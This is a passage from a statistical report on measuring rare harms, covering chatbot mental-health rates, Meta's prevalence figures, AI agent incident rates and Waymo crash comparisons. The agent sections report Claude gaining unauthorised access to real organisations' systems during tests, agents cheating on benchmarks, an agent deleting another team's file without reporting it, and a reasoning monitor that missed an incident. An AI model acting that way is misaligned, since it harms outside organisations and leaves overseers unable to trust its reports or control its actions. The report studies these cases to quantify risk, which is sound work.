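If we know the rate per message, we can estimate how many people it affects, but only with an assumption about how the messages are spread. Let p be the probability that a message has some feature and n the number of messages a person sends. The probability that one message lacks the feature is 1 − p. If the messages are independent of one another, the probability that all n lack it is (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one has it is:

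P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

OpenAI's figures on psychosis and mania are a good test of the formula because the company published rates per user and per message and described both in the same words, which it did not do for suicide. Users send 18 billion messages a week, an average of 22.5 for each of the 800 million weekly users. At a rate of 0.01% per message, the formula gives 1 − 0.9999^22.5 = 0.22% of users, or 1.8 million people. OpenAI reported 0.07%, or 560,000 people. (From here to the end of the section, the arithmetic is this report's own unless a source is named.)

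The most likely explanation is that the same people send several such messages. The 560,000 users with signs of psychosis or mania would send 1.8 million messages showing those signs in a week, an average of 3.2 each. The figures on emotional attachment show the same pattern. At 0.03% of messages, the formula predicts 0.67% of users, but OpenAI reported 0.15%, or an average of 4.5 such messages each.

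The inputs are rough, but that alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The totals for messages and users may not come from the same week. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 700 million in mid-2025. If the 18 billion messages date from then, the average is 25.7 messages per user and the formula gives 0.26%, which slightly widens the gap. Rounding matters more. A published 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, and the 0.07% is also rounded. Allowing for both gives between 1.5 and 5.2 messages per person, so the concentration could be mild or strong, but rounding doesn't remove it.

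Differences in how much people use ChatGPT don't explain the gap either. Suppose that a tenth of users send half of all messages, or 112.5 each, while the rest send 12.5 each. If signs of psychosis appeared in messages at random, 0.22% of users would still send at least one of these messages, because the rate is so low that even a heavy user would rarely send two.

A difference in criteria could explain it, despite the shared wording. If OpenAI's system requires several worrying messages before it counts a user, it would leave out people who sent only one, and the share of users would be too low to compare with the share of messages. OpenAI's post doesn't describe how the system decides which users to count based on their messages. A concentration of such messages among a few users also doesn't prove that those users are ill, since a novelist writing a delusional character could send dozens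 in a week.

The formula fails here because psychosis and mania last longer than a single message, so one worrying message makes another from the same person more likely. Such clustering always makes the formula overestimate the number of people affected. If the rate p is the same on every occasion and everyone has n occasions, the true share of people affected is between p, if the same people are affected every time, and n × p, if nobody is affected twice. For 22.5 messages at 0.01%, the range is 0.01% to 0.225%, which includes OpenAI's 0.07%.

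### From weeks to years

The same limits apply to weeks. If the same people use ChatGPT all year, the yearly share with signs of psychosis or mania lies between the weekly share of 0.07% and 52 × 0.07% = 3.64%. Treating the weeks as independent gives 1 − 0.9993^52 = 3.58%, which is close to the maximum and surely too high, because these conditions often last for weeks or months.

We can narrow the range by assuming how long an episode lasts. Suppose each affected person has one episode of D weeks and the weekly share stays constant. In every week after the first, 1/D of the cases are new, so the yearly share is:

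yearly share = weekly share × (1 + 51/D)

This gives 0.07% × 13.75 = 0.96% if episodes last four weeks, and 0.37% if they last twelve (both durations are invented). A seemingly modest uncertainty about duration therefore changes the yearly figure by a factor of 2.6. In a population of 800 million, that is the difference between 2.9 million and 7.7 million people.

Multiplying the weekly rate by 52 gives the average number of affected weeks per user in a year, 0.036. A helpline that supports people week by week might want that number, but a parent would be wrong to read it as a 3.6% chance that their child will be affected.

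People also join and leave, so more people use ChatGPT over a year than in a typical week. If twice as many do, and the same 560,000 are affected throughout, the yearly share is 0.035%, half the weekly share. A yearly rate therefore needs a rule for who counts as a user, such as everyone active in at least ten weeks.

OpenAI could count the affected accounts over a year directly. Outside researchers would need chat histories that cover many weeks of the same person's use. *How People Use ChatGPT* describes one way to get them, in which 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan uploaded their complete ChatGPT histories. The study concerns ordinary use, not psychosis, and a sample of that size would contain about one affected person in a typical week. Over a year, it would contain about one if the same people were affected every week and about 46 if different people were affected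 each week, so even a small sample could rule out one of these extremes. The result would be less reliable if people with psychosis were unusually unwilling to share their chats, which seems likely.

### Heavy users and long conversations

An average rate per user can fall without anybody becoming safer. ChatGPT grew from about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025 to about 800 million in October. Suppose that 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week at both times, and that none of the 100 million new users did. The share would have fallen from 0.08% (a figure invented for this example) to 0.07%. New users are often light users who are only trying the product, so a fast-growing company should expect its rate to fall somewhat for this reason.

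The mix of users can also reverse a comparison between two companies. In this invented example, chatbot A is safer than chatbot B for heavy users and for light users, but its overall rate is more than twice as high:

| | Harm among heavy users | Harm among light users | Share of heavy users | Overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot A | 0.8% | 0.08% | 50% | 0.44% |
| Chatbot B | 1.0% | 0.10% | 10% | 0.19% |

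This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. The usual remedy is to apply both chatbots' rates to the same mix of users. If half of each chatbot's users were heavy users, B's overall rate would be 0.55% and A's would be lower.

Dividing by hours counts a heavy user as more exposure than a light user, but it treats ten people who each use a chatbot for an hour as equivalent to one person who uses it for ten hours. That is reasonable only if every hour carries the same risk. If a chatbot starts to go along with a delusion only after several hours of use, only the ten-hour user is at risk. Estimating how risk changes with the amount of exposure, which epidemiologists call a dose-response relation, requires separate rates for light, moderate and heavy use. OpenAI's October 2025 post has no such breakdown.

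Conversation length may matter. In a post, OpenAI described long conversations as particularly challenging and reported that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in them, on deliberately difficult tests. The post doesn't specify whether this is a percentage of conversations or of replies. If 95% of conversations contain no bad reply, one in 20 goes wrong. If 95% of replies are good and errors are independent, a conversation with 50 replies has a 1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92% chance of containing at least one bad reply. Errors in the same conversation probably aren't independent, so the actual chance would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

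Even a clear rise in harm with hours of use wouldn't show that the hours caused it. A person who becomes manic may sleep less and talk to the chatbot through the night, in which case the illness causes the heavy use. Following the same people over time would help, because it would show whether the long sessions or the symptoms came first.

### Views or people: the dispute over Meta's figures

Social-media companies had a similar argument over units several years before chatbot companies did. Meta publishes a measure it calls prevalence, the share of content views that go to posts or comments that break its rules. Epidemiologists use the word for a share of people. Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (Davis and Bhattacharyya, 2021) reported that users saw bullying and harassment 14 to 15 times per 10,000 views on Facebook and 5 to 6 times per 10,000 on Instagram.

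Meta also surveyed its users, and those results look very different. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Facebook who later consulted on user well-being at Instagram, emailed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in October 2021. He wrote that 51% of Instagram users had had a bad or harmful experience in the previous seven days. The email is among the company records he gave the US Senate (Bejar, 2023, *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*).

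The documents cover two surveys. The Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey (TRIPS) mostly asked about problems that Meta's rules cover. The Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) asked about a wider range, according to slides from Instagram (2024) that later became a court exhibit. Instagram collected the BEEF data in June and July 2021, and Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* reports 270,000 responses. Social Media Today reports TRIPS results that 33 American states cited in a lawsuit against Meta.

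| What Meta measured | Unit | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bullying and harassment on Facebook | Views | 0.14–0.15% | Davis and Bhattacharyya |
| Bullying and harassment on Instagram | Views | 0.05–0.06% | Davis and Bhattacharyya |
| Hate speech on Meta's platforms | Views | 0.10–0.11% | Social Media Today |
| Witnessing hate speech or discrimination on Facebook | Users, past seven days | 17.6% | Social Media Today |
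| Witnessing hate speech or discrimination on Instagram | Users, past seven days | 19.3% | Social Media Today |
| Any bad or harmful experience on Instagram | Users, past seven days | 51% | Bejar |
| Unwanted sexual advances on Instagram, ages 13–15 | Users, past seven days | 13% | Tansa |

The states argued that Meta advertised low rates and left out surveys with much higher ones. But hate speech can appear in 0.1% of views and still be seen by 19% of users. If it appeared at random in 0.105% of views, someone who saw 200 posts a week would have a 19% chance of seeing some, and someone who saw 1,000 would have a 65% chance. Many people scroll through far more than 200, so on these assumptions the survey result is, if anything, surprisingly low. Hate speech probably clusters in some users' feeds, as signs of psychosis seem to cluster in some users' messages.

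Bejar's better argument is that the numerator leaves out harm that doesn't break Meta's rules. Someone commented "Get back to the kitchen" on his sixteen-year-old daughter's post about cars. The comment upset her deeply but was far from breaking the rules, so it would never have counted towards prevalence. He told Zuckerberg that nobody at the company knew how much of the content users experienced as harassment or racism violated its policies, and suggested the share might be a single-digit percentage.

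Davis and Bhattacharyya acknowledged that their metric includes only bullying that Meta can recognise without further information, such as a report from the victim. The same crude greeting may be a joke between friends or an insult from a stranger, and the text alone doesn't show which. Dividing by views adds another distortion because it weights each comment by its audience. A threat that only the victim reads counts as one view, the same as one bystander's glance at an insult under a popular video.

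Surveys also have weaknesses, because people decide for themselves what counts as a bad experience and may misremember when it happened. TRIPS included the answer "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" to discourage people from reporting older experiences as recent. Meta counted only experiences from the past seven days.

The survey figures also contained a denominator error. Bejar's email to Zuckerberg put the share of 13-to-15-year-olds who had received unwanted advances at 24.4%. Bejar later explained that the company's researchers had given him percentages of those who had reported some bad experience, not of everyone that age. The corrected figure is the 13% in the table. If that was the only correction, about 53% of the age group had reported a bad experience (13 ÷ 24.4), and the email's 21.8% for bullying should have been about 12%.

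In *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), Meta spokesman Andy Stone called it "absurd" to suggest a conflict between user surveys and prevalence, and said the company acted on both. Bejar and a former colleague said that managers who had built their careers on lowering prevalence didn't welcome the idea that the approach wasn't working. Both accounts could be true, because a company can run user surveys and still reward its managers for lowering prevalence.

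The courts have not decided which figure Meta should have given the public. The states' case went to trial in August 2026 with the broader claim that the company "lied about how dangerous it was" (California Attorney General, *Ahead of Opening Statements, Attorney General Bonta Lays Out Case Against Meta*, 2026). Eight days after the trial opened, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (Ruwitch, 2026) reported that the two sides had settled.

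Views are a sensible unit for an engineer checking whether a new filter removes more hate speech. The survey, despite its flaws, is the better guide for a parent or regulator who wants to know how many teenagers run into harm. To connect the two measures, Meta would have to ask people which post or message had upset them and then check whether it broke the rules. The TRIPS team had listed the first step, linking survey answers to specific content, among its goals for the following two years.

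## Judging rare failures by AI agents

Units that suit chatbots, such as messages, are a poor fit for AI agents because an agent can work for many hours on a single instruction. Someone might ask an agent in the morning to find out why a website is slow and read its answer in the evening. In between, the agent may have run hundreds of commands, any of which could have deleted something important. If we count messages, that whole day is one unit of exposure, the same as a request for a recipe.

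Researchers mostly count runs. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and its written record is a transcript. Runs are easy to count, but one may last a minute and another a day. Counting hours of autonomous work accounts for this difference. Counting consequential actions, such as deleting a file or making a payment, excludes the time an agent spends reading. Counting opportunities for a particular harm is narrower still. For example, an agent without access to a bank account has no opportunity to empty it, however long it works.

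A harm rate also needs a unit for its numerator. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes a group of OpenAI's agents that hijacked a German wiki about coding and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. This could be counted as one incident or as more than 15,000 actions.

### Seven runs and five rates

In July 2026 Anthropic searched its records for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from tests that should have had no connection to it. In these tests, Claude had to obtain a hidden piece of information from a fictional organisation's computers. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and in some runs Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

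Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six of 141,006 runs. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation. They reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and Claude carried on after recognising that the system was real. Another run affected 15 outside systems. In the remaining run, the model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by publication had noticed anything.

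The July search had missed some transcripts of runs with internet access. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident among them, a single run from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

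Anthropic also built a simulated copy of one of the scenarios. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the original incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. These figures give at least five rates. (From here on, the arithmetic in this section is its own unless a source is named.)

| Calculation | Rate | What it describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 runs ÷ 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 | How often a cybersecurity test ended in unauthorised access, among tests where Claude might have reached the internet |
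| 3 incidents ÷ 141,006 | 1 in 47,000 | The same, with the four runs against one organisation counted once |
| 7 runs ÷ 9.2 million | 1 in 1.3 million | How often it happened among transcripts with signs of internet access |
| 7 runs ÷ 481 million | 1 in 69 million | How often it happened across everything Anthropic searched |
| Simulated copy of one scenario | 4 in 5 | How often Mythos 5 did serious harm once it was in that situation |

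The highest rate is about 55 million times the lowest. The lowest rate is the least informative, because most of the 481 million transcripts probably came from tasks in which Claude had no real system to attack and no reason to look for one. The collection also includes logs of subagents, which do parts of an agent's work, so one run can add several transcripts to the denominator.

What we'd want to know is how many runs offered a real opportunity. The internet connection had to be open, contrary to what the prompt stated. It also seems to have mattered that Claude could not finish the exercise by legitimate means, because Anthropic had never before tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. The 141,006 runs are ones in which Claude "could have obtained" internet access, which is closer to an opportunity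 but still too broad. Anthropic has not said how many runs met both conditions. If there were ten, Claude failed in 70% of them. If there were 1,000, it failed in 0.7%, and if there were 100,000, in 0.007%. (All three denominators are invented.)

Suppose that the simulation closely reproduces the real situation and that Mythos 5 does serious harm in 80% of simulated runs. If the model had faced the real situation four times, the probability that it would have done serious harm at most once is 0.2⁴ + 4 × 0.8 × 0.2³ = 2.7%. Anthropic found only one such run, so Mythos 5 probably faced that situation fewer than four times. On this reading, the rate of 1 in 23,500 is low mainly because Anthropic rarely put its models in that situation by mistake, and we can learn little from it about how they behave there.

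The simulated scenario may not give a fair failure rate, though. Anthropic chose it because Mythos 5 had already failed in it, and choosing a scenario that way tends to produce a high rate. The company also doubts how well a simulation can predict behaviour on the real internet, and it considers this failure unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack.

The rate can also be calculated per hour of active work. Each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours. If all 141,006 runs had been that long, they would have totalled 1.4 to 4.8 million hours, or one harmful run per 235,000 to 799,000 hours. Most runs were probably far shorter. If the average were one hour (an invented figure), the rate would be one harmful run per 23,500 hours.

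The length of these seven runs is also a reason to doubt that every hour carries the same risk. Claude may have turned to outside systems only after hours of failing at the intended task, in which case a twenty-minute run offered hardly any opportunity for harm. Or the attacks themselves may have made the runs long. Anthropic could help separate these explanations by publishing the lengths of the harmless runs and the hour at which each of the seven went wrong.

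### What a few events can prove

Even with a perfect denominator, three incidents are a small number on which to base a rate. Statisticians usually describe rare events with the Poisson distribution, which applies when events happen independently and at a constant average rate. If we expect λ events, the probability of seeing exactly k is:

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

A 95% interval contains the values of λ that fit the observed count reasonably well. If λ were at the lower end, the chance of seeing at least that many events would be 2.5%, and if it were at the upper end, the chance of seeing that many or fewer would be 2.5%. For three events, the interval runs from 0.62 to 8.8. Dividing by 141,006 gives a rate between 1 in 228,000 and 1 in 16,000, a fourteenfold range. For six events, the interval is 2.2 to 13.1, or 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 10,800.

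The narrower interval based on six runs is misleading because the runs were not independent. In four of them, the same model attempted the same exercise, with the same flaw in its setup. Once one of these runs had gone wrong, the others were far more likely to go wrong too, so it is better to base the interval on three incidents.

Agents that work together can be even less independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied cheating in networks of 256 agents that could see some of one another's work. Among agents with a neighbour who cheated, 44% cheated too, compared with 2% of the others. If 60 agents in such a network cheat, it could be because one did and the rest copied it. Treating those as 60 independent events in the Poisson formula would then give an interval that is much too narrow.

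Often there are no events at all. If the true rate is p, the probability of getting through n independent opportunities without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 opportunities without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, but not that it is zero. Statisticians call this approximation, 3 divided by the number of opportunities, the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If Anthropic's July search of 141,006 runs had found no incidents, the upper limit would have been about 1 in 47,000. The search found three incidents, which is the same rate, so even finding none would barely have excluded that rate.

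The best-known use of this reasoning concerns driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the American research institute RAND, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the answer was 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, enough for some 96 deaths at the human rate. (Less serious crashes are more common, so companies can compare those rates much sooner.)

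Agents build up exposure much faster than cars do, since a company can run thousands of copies at once, but opportunities for serious harm are rarer. To show that an agent does serious harm in fewer than one in a million opportunities, a company would need three million of them without a failure. Even a search of 481 million transcripts may not include that many. If only 1,000 transcripts contained an opportunity (an invented number) and none had ended badly, the upper limit on the failure rate per opportunity would have been 0.3%.

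The rule of three also assumes that somebody would have noticed any failure. Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents again, but four successes out of four only show with 95% confidence that a search catches at least 47% of such cases (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Some cases may be especially hard to catch. When Anthropic tried a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's conclusion that everything was simulated.

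### Chosen scenarios and ordinary work

When agents rarely have opportunities to cheat, researchers can create them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable ways to cheat into a set of programming tasks. Every task then contains a known opportunity, and a program can check whether the agent took it, so no person or other AI model has to judge.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a larger comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and two versions of Google's Gemini 4 cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100 MB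 file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, so these figures are good evidence that the models differ. But small gaps at the top of the ranking mean little. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario, and never in the other 24, would score 0.2 ÷ 25 = 0.8%. If it cheated in two-fifths of those runs, it would score 1.6%. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, so one extra cheating run can sometimes account for much of a gap that size.

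Nor is 62.8% the share of ordinary work in which Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats. The average gives every scenario the same weight, however often its situation comes up in practice. To get from a test to ordinary use, we need one more number:

harm rate in use = share of runs with an opportunity × probability of harm given an opportunity

Suppose that one ordinary run in 1,000 offers a comparable opportunity to cheat. Gemini 3.8 Flash would then cheat in 0.063% of runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.0008%. If one run in ten offers the opportunity, the rates would be 6.3% and 0.08%. (Both opportunity frequencies are invented.) The ratio between the models is the same in both cases, but a company deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised needs to know how often the agent would cheat.

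Ordinary use is where the data are worst. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats fixed tests separately from the monitoring of agents in training and at work, and discusses how well tests predict behaviour outside them. What outsiders mostly get from ordinary use, though, is a list of cases. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, and most dated from May or June. The list gives no number of runs, hours or users by which to divide. If OpenAI's agents had completed ten million runs in the period, 19 cases would be 1 in 526,000. With a billion runs, they would be 1 in 53 million. (Both totals are invented.)

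The list of 19 is also incomplete. It includes six cases that OpenAI released in September, the first under a new disclosure framework, which Forlini (2026) described in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the German wiki case earlier because it resembled others it had already shared. Leaving out similar cases may be a sensible way to choose examples, but it makes the count useless as a numerator, since a failure that happened fifty times could appear on the list once.

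Independent collections have the same gap. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 13 incidents involving Claude Mythos Preview, seven involving Opus 4.7 and one involving Opus 4.6, all taken from Anthropic's reports on its own models. These counts don't show that Mythos Preview was 13 times as dangerous as Opus 4.6, because people may have used it more, given it harder tasks or written up its failures in more detail.

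### When a new model replaces the old one

A long clean record may be weak evidence about the next model. Drivers change slowly, so last year's road death rate is a decent guide to this year's, but AI companies replace their models every few months. How often the agent has an opportunity to do harm, how often it takes one and how much damage it then does can all change at once.

Newer models took opportunities to misbehave less often than older ones in one set of tests and more often in another. In Anthropic's replication, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time, against about 80% for Mythos 5. But *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.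 Using the older models' rates to predict the newer models' behaviour would have overestimated misbehaviour in the first case and underestimated it in the second. Both results come from simulations, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks.

Harm can increase even if agents misbehave no more often. The Decoder reports that AISI warned that a constant rate of cheating could have worse consequences in more capable models, which may find methods that do more harm and are harder to detect. Suppose a hypothetical agent tries something dangerous in one run in 10,000 and succeeds in 1% of those attempts, or once per million runs. If its successor tries just as rarely but succeeds half the time, there are 50 successes per million runs. Someone who counted only successes would see a fiftyfold increase, although the successor was no more inclined to misbehave.

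This is the main difficulty with Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues partly from experience with earlier models, and it lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

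In METR's October review of the argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

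If they are right, a record without catastrophes is mostly evidence that the models could not cause one. Once a model could, the record would no longer be reassuring, however many runs it covered. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, although METR said that Anthropic made no redactions and that the conclusions did not change.

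In an earlier review, in March, METR (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", and said that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The rule of three can't give a bound from this record, because it is zero events over an unknown n. METR's reasoning is still sound up to a point, since weeks of heavy use would probably have exposed a model that often caused obvious harm. But an early version of the same model had gained access to a real organisation's systems in a test that January, and Anthropic did not discover this until months later. The discovery doesn't contradict METR's statement, which was about public use, but it shows that a serious incident can go unnoticed for longer than the period used to support such reassurance.

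An older model's failure rate is still a better starting point than a guess if the new model has similar training and does similar work. That rate should count for less the more capable the new model is. A company that relies on it should at least run both models through the same scenarios, as Anthropic and AISI did.

### Would an employee have done better?

A business that hands work to an agent may reasonably compare it with the person who used to do the job. The natural unit is the worker-year, about 2,000 hours. If Anthropic's 141,006 runs had all lasted 10 to 34 hours, the rate would be one harmful run per 118 to 400 worker-years. If they had averaged one hour, it would be one per 12 worker-years. The agent's rate is therefore uncertain by a factor of more than 30, even before we estimate the human rate.

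The data on human misconduct are worse. For *Occupational Fraud 2024*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, collected 1,921 cases of fraud by employees and managers. It gathered them from fraud examiners, not from a known population of workers, so they are a count without a denominator, like OpenAI's 19. Surveys do have a denominator. In the National Business Ethics Survey of 2013, 41% of American workers said they had seen misconduct at work in the past year. But that is the share who saw misconduct, and ten people may have seen the same colleague break the same rule. The figure also covers everything from abusive behaviour to lying, most of which has no equivalent in an agent's run.

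A deeper difference between agents and employees is that copies of an agent share the same weaknesses. If one of ten thousand copies misreads a certain kind of instruction, many others probably will too, whereas ten thousand employees have different habits and make different mistakes. Even if the average failure rate per worker-year were equal, the agents' failures would be more likely to happen all at once.

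The closest human counterparts for Anthropic's incidents are professional security testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems. Their contracts normally specify which systems they may touch, so one could count how often they attack the wrong one, but no such rate seems to be public. Anthropic suggested that a human participant who went to the same lengths as Mythos 5 would probably have realized that this was no longer just an exercise. That is plausible, but it is a judgment about a hypothetical person and not based on how often real testers make this mistake.

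A small experiment would be more informative than any existing statistic on employee misconduct. Researchers could give 30 security testers the simulated exercise that Anthropic gave to Mythos 5, with the same misleading instructions and the same open connection. If none of them took the harmful action, the rule of three would put the human rate below about 10%, compared with 80% for Mythos 5 and 30% for its successors. If half of them took it, the exercise would be largely to blame.

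## Building a fair human baseline: the case of driverless cars

Unlike hacking exercises, driving has a record of human performance. American states keep databases of police-reported crashes, and the federal government estimates how many miles people drive in each urban area. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, must report its crashes and voluntarily publishes its mileage. We can therefore calculate crashes per mile for both. Using the raw database figures makes Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as human drivers, but a matched comparison puts its crash rate at about a third of theirs.

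The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, published that matched comparison in July 2026. Its main difficulty was that people and companies report different events. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those crashes. Around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

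Driverless car companies report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) under its Standing General Order. Until June 2025 this rule covered any physical contact, so a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot could appear in the crash data. NHTSA has since added a damage threshold closer to the one for police reports. Companies are still more likely than private drivers to report every crash they are required to, because they could lose their business for ignoring a federal rule.

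### The IIHS study step by step

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. These described only 977 separate incidents, because companies file updates and two companies sometimes report the same crash. The researchers removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads, were not crashes or occurred while a person was driving. They removed two more because the descriptions lacked enough detail, which left 736.

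They then read the description of each incident and asked whether "a reasonable person" would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, the incident usually did not count. At least two of the three authors had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they didn't. They judged 80 incidents reportable, 79 possibly reportable and 577 not reportable. To avoid undercounting crashes, they included the possibly reportable incidents, for a total of 159, or 22% of the 736. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no driver inside.

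The study calculated the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and official mileage in the same four urban areas and the same years. It left out interstates and freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use them. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would probably have made the human rate unfairly low. The study counted every vehicle in a crash, so a collision between two human drivers added two to the human total.

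| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles, millions | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate compared with the human rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.555 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
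| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The human total was 900,509 crashes in 222 billion miles. The 95% interval for the overall difference runs from 60% to 75% lower.

Austin's result is very weak evidence because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there. With one crash instead of two, its rate would have been 48% below the human rate. (From here on, the calculations in this section are this report's own unless a source is named.) The paper reports the actual rate as 3% above the human rate, which differs slightly from this report's calculation, apparently because the paper used rounded rates. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and according to its own figures, its rate of injury crashes there was 84% below the human rate.

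The overall result could also mislead, because Los Angeles supplied 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. To remove this effect, we can multiply Waymo's miles in each city and year by the human crash rate for that city and year. Human drivers would have had about 206 crashes over the same distance. Waymo had 64, which is 69% fewer, so the mix of cities barely changes the result.

Phoenix strongly affects this result, though, because it supplied more than half of Waymo's miles, and Arizona's threshold for police reports was $300 of damage, against $1,000 in California and Texas. Its human record therefore probably includes crashes too minor to count elsewhere. In the other three cities, human drivers would have had about 57 crashes and Waymo had 33, or 42% fewer. San Francisco probably biases the result the other way. The human data for that city include Oakland and other surrounding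 areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the dense city itself, where crashes are likely more common.

### What happens without matching

Waymo's driverless cars account for 372 of the 736 incidents. Teoh and colleagues judged 25 of them reportable, 39 possibly reportable and 308 not reportable. Waymo's rate therefore depends heavily on where one draws the line:

| What counts as a crash | Waymo crashes | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
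| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only clearly reportable incidents | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Clearly and possibly reportable incidents | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All incidents in the cleaned federal data | 372 | 7.45 | More than 80% higher |

The last row compares all Waymo crashes, including those that only scratched a bumper, with human crashes that were reported to police. It is a bad comparison, but anyone who downloads the two databases and divides by mileage will get something like it.

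The result depends on the authors' judgment about which incidents were reportable. Waymo would need 203 crashes to match the human rate, which would mean the authors wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 incidents they judged not reportable, or 45%. That is hard to believe, since most of those incidents left a scratch or a dent.

A smaller error is more likely. The federal reports mention police involvement for 16% of the incidents that Teoh and colleagues judged not reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the clear ones. The researchers concluded that their method was conservative, because the police seem to have stayed away from many of the crashes it counted. But the same percentages imply that the police were involved in about 180 of the 736 incidents, more than the 159 that the researchers counted. If the percentages also hold for Waymo's driverless cars, the police were involved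 in about 83 of the 372 incidents, and Waymo's rate was 59% below the human one. That estimate may be too harsh on Waymo, since police officers might attend a minor crash because it involves a robotaxi.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar test to the same kind of reports. The model classified 26.8% of incidents as possibly reportable, against the institute's 21.6%. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, Waymo would have about 79 crashes and a crash rate 61% below the human rate. The 68% figure is therefore uncertain, but two quite different checks give a reduction of around 60%.

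Jang also found a weakness in the descriptions, which the companies write. In 18% of crashes where a separate field recorded an airbag deployment, the model classified the crash as not reportable because the description didn't mention the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided this mistake by using the recorded airbag data.

### Other ways to deal with unreported crashes

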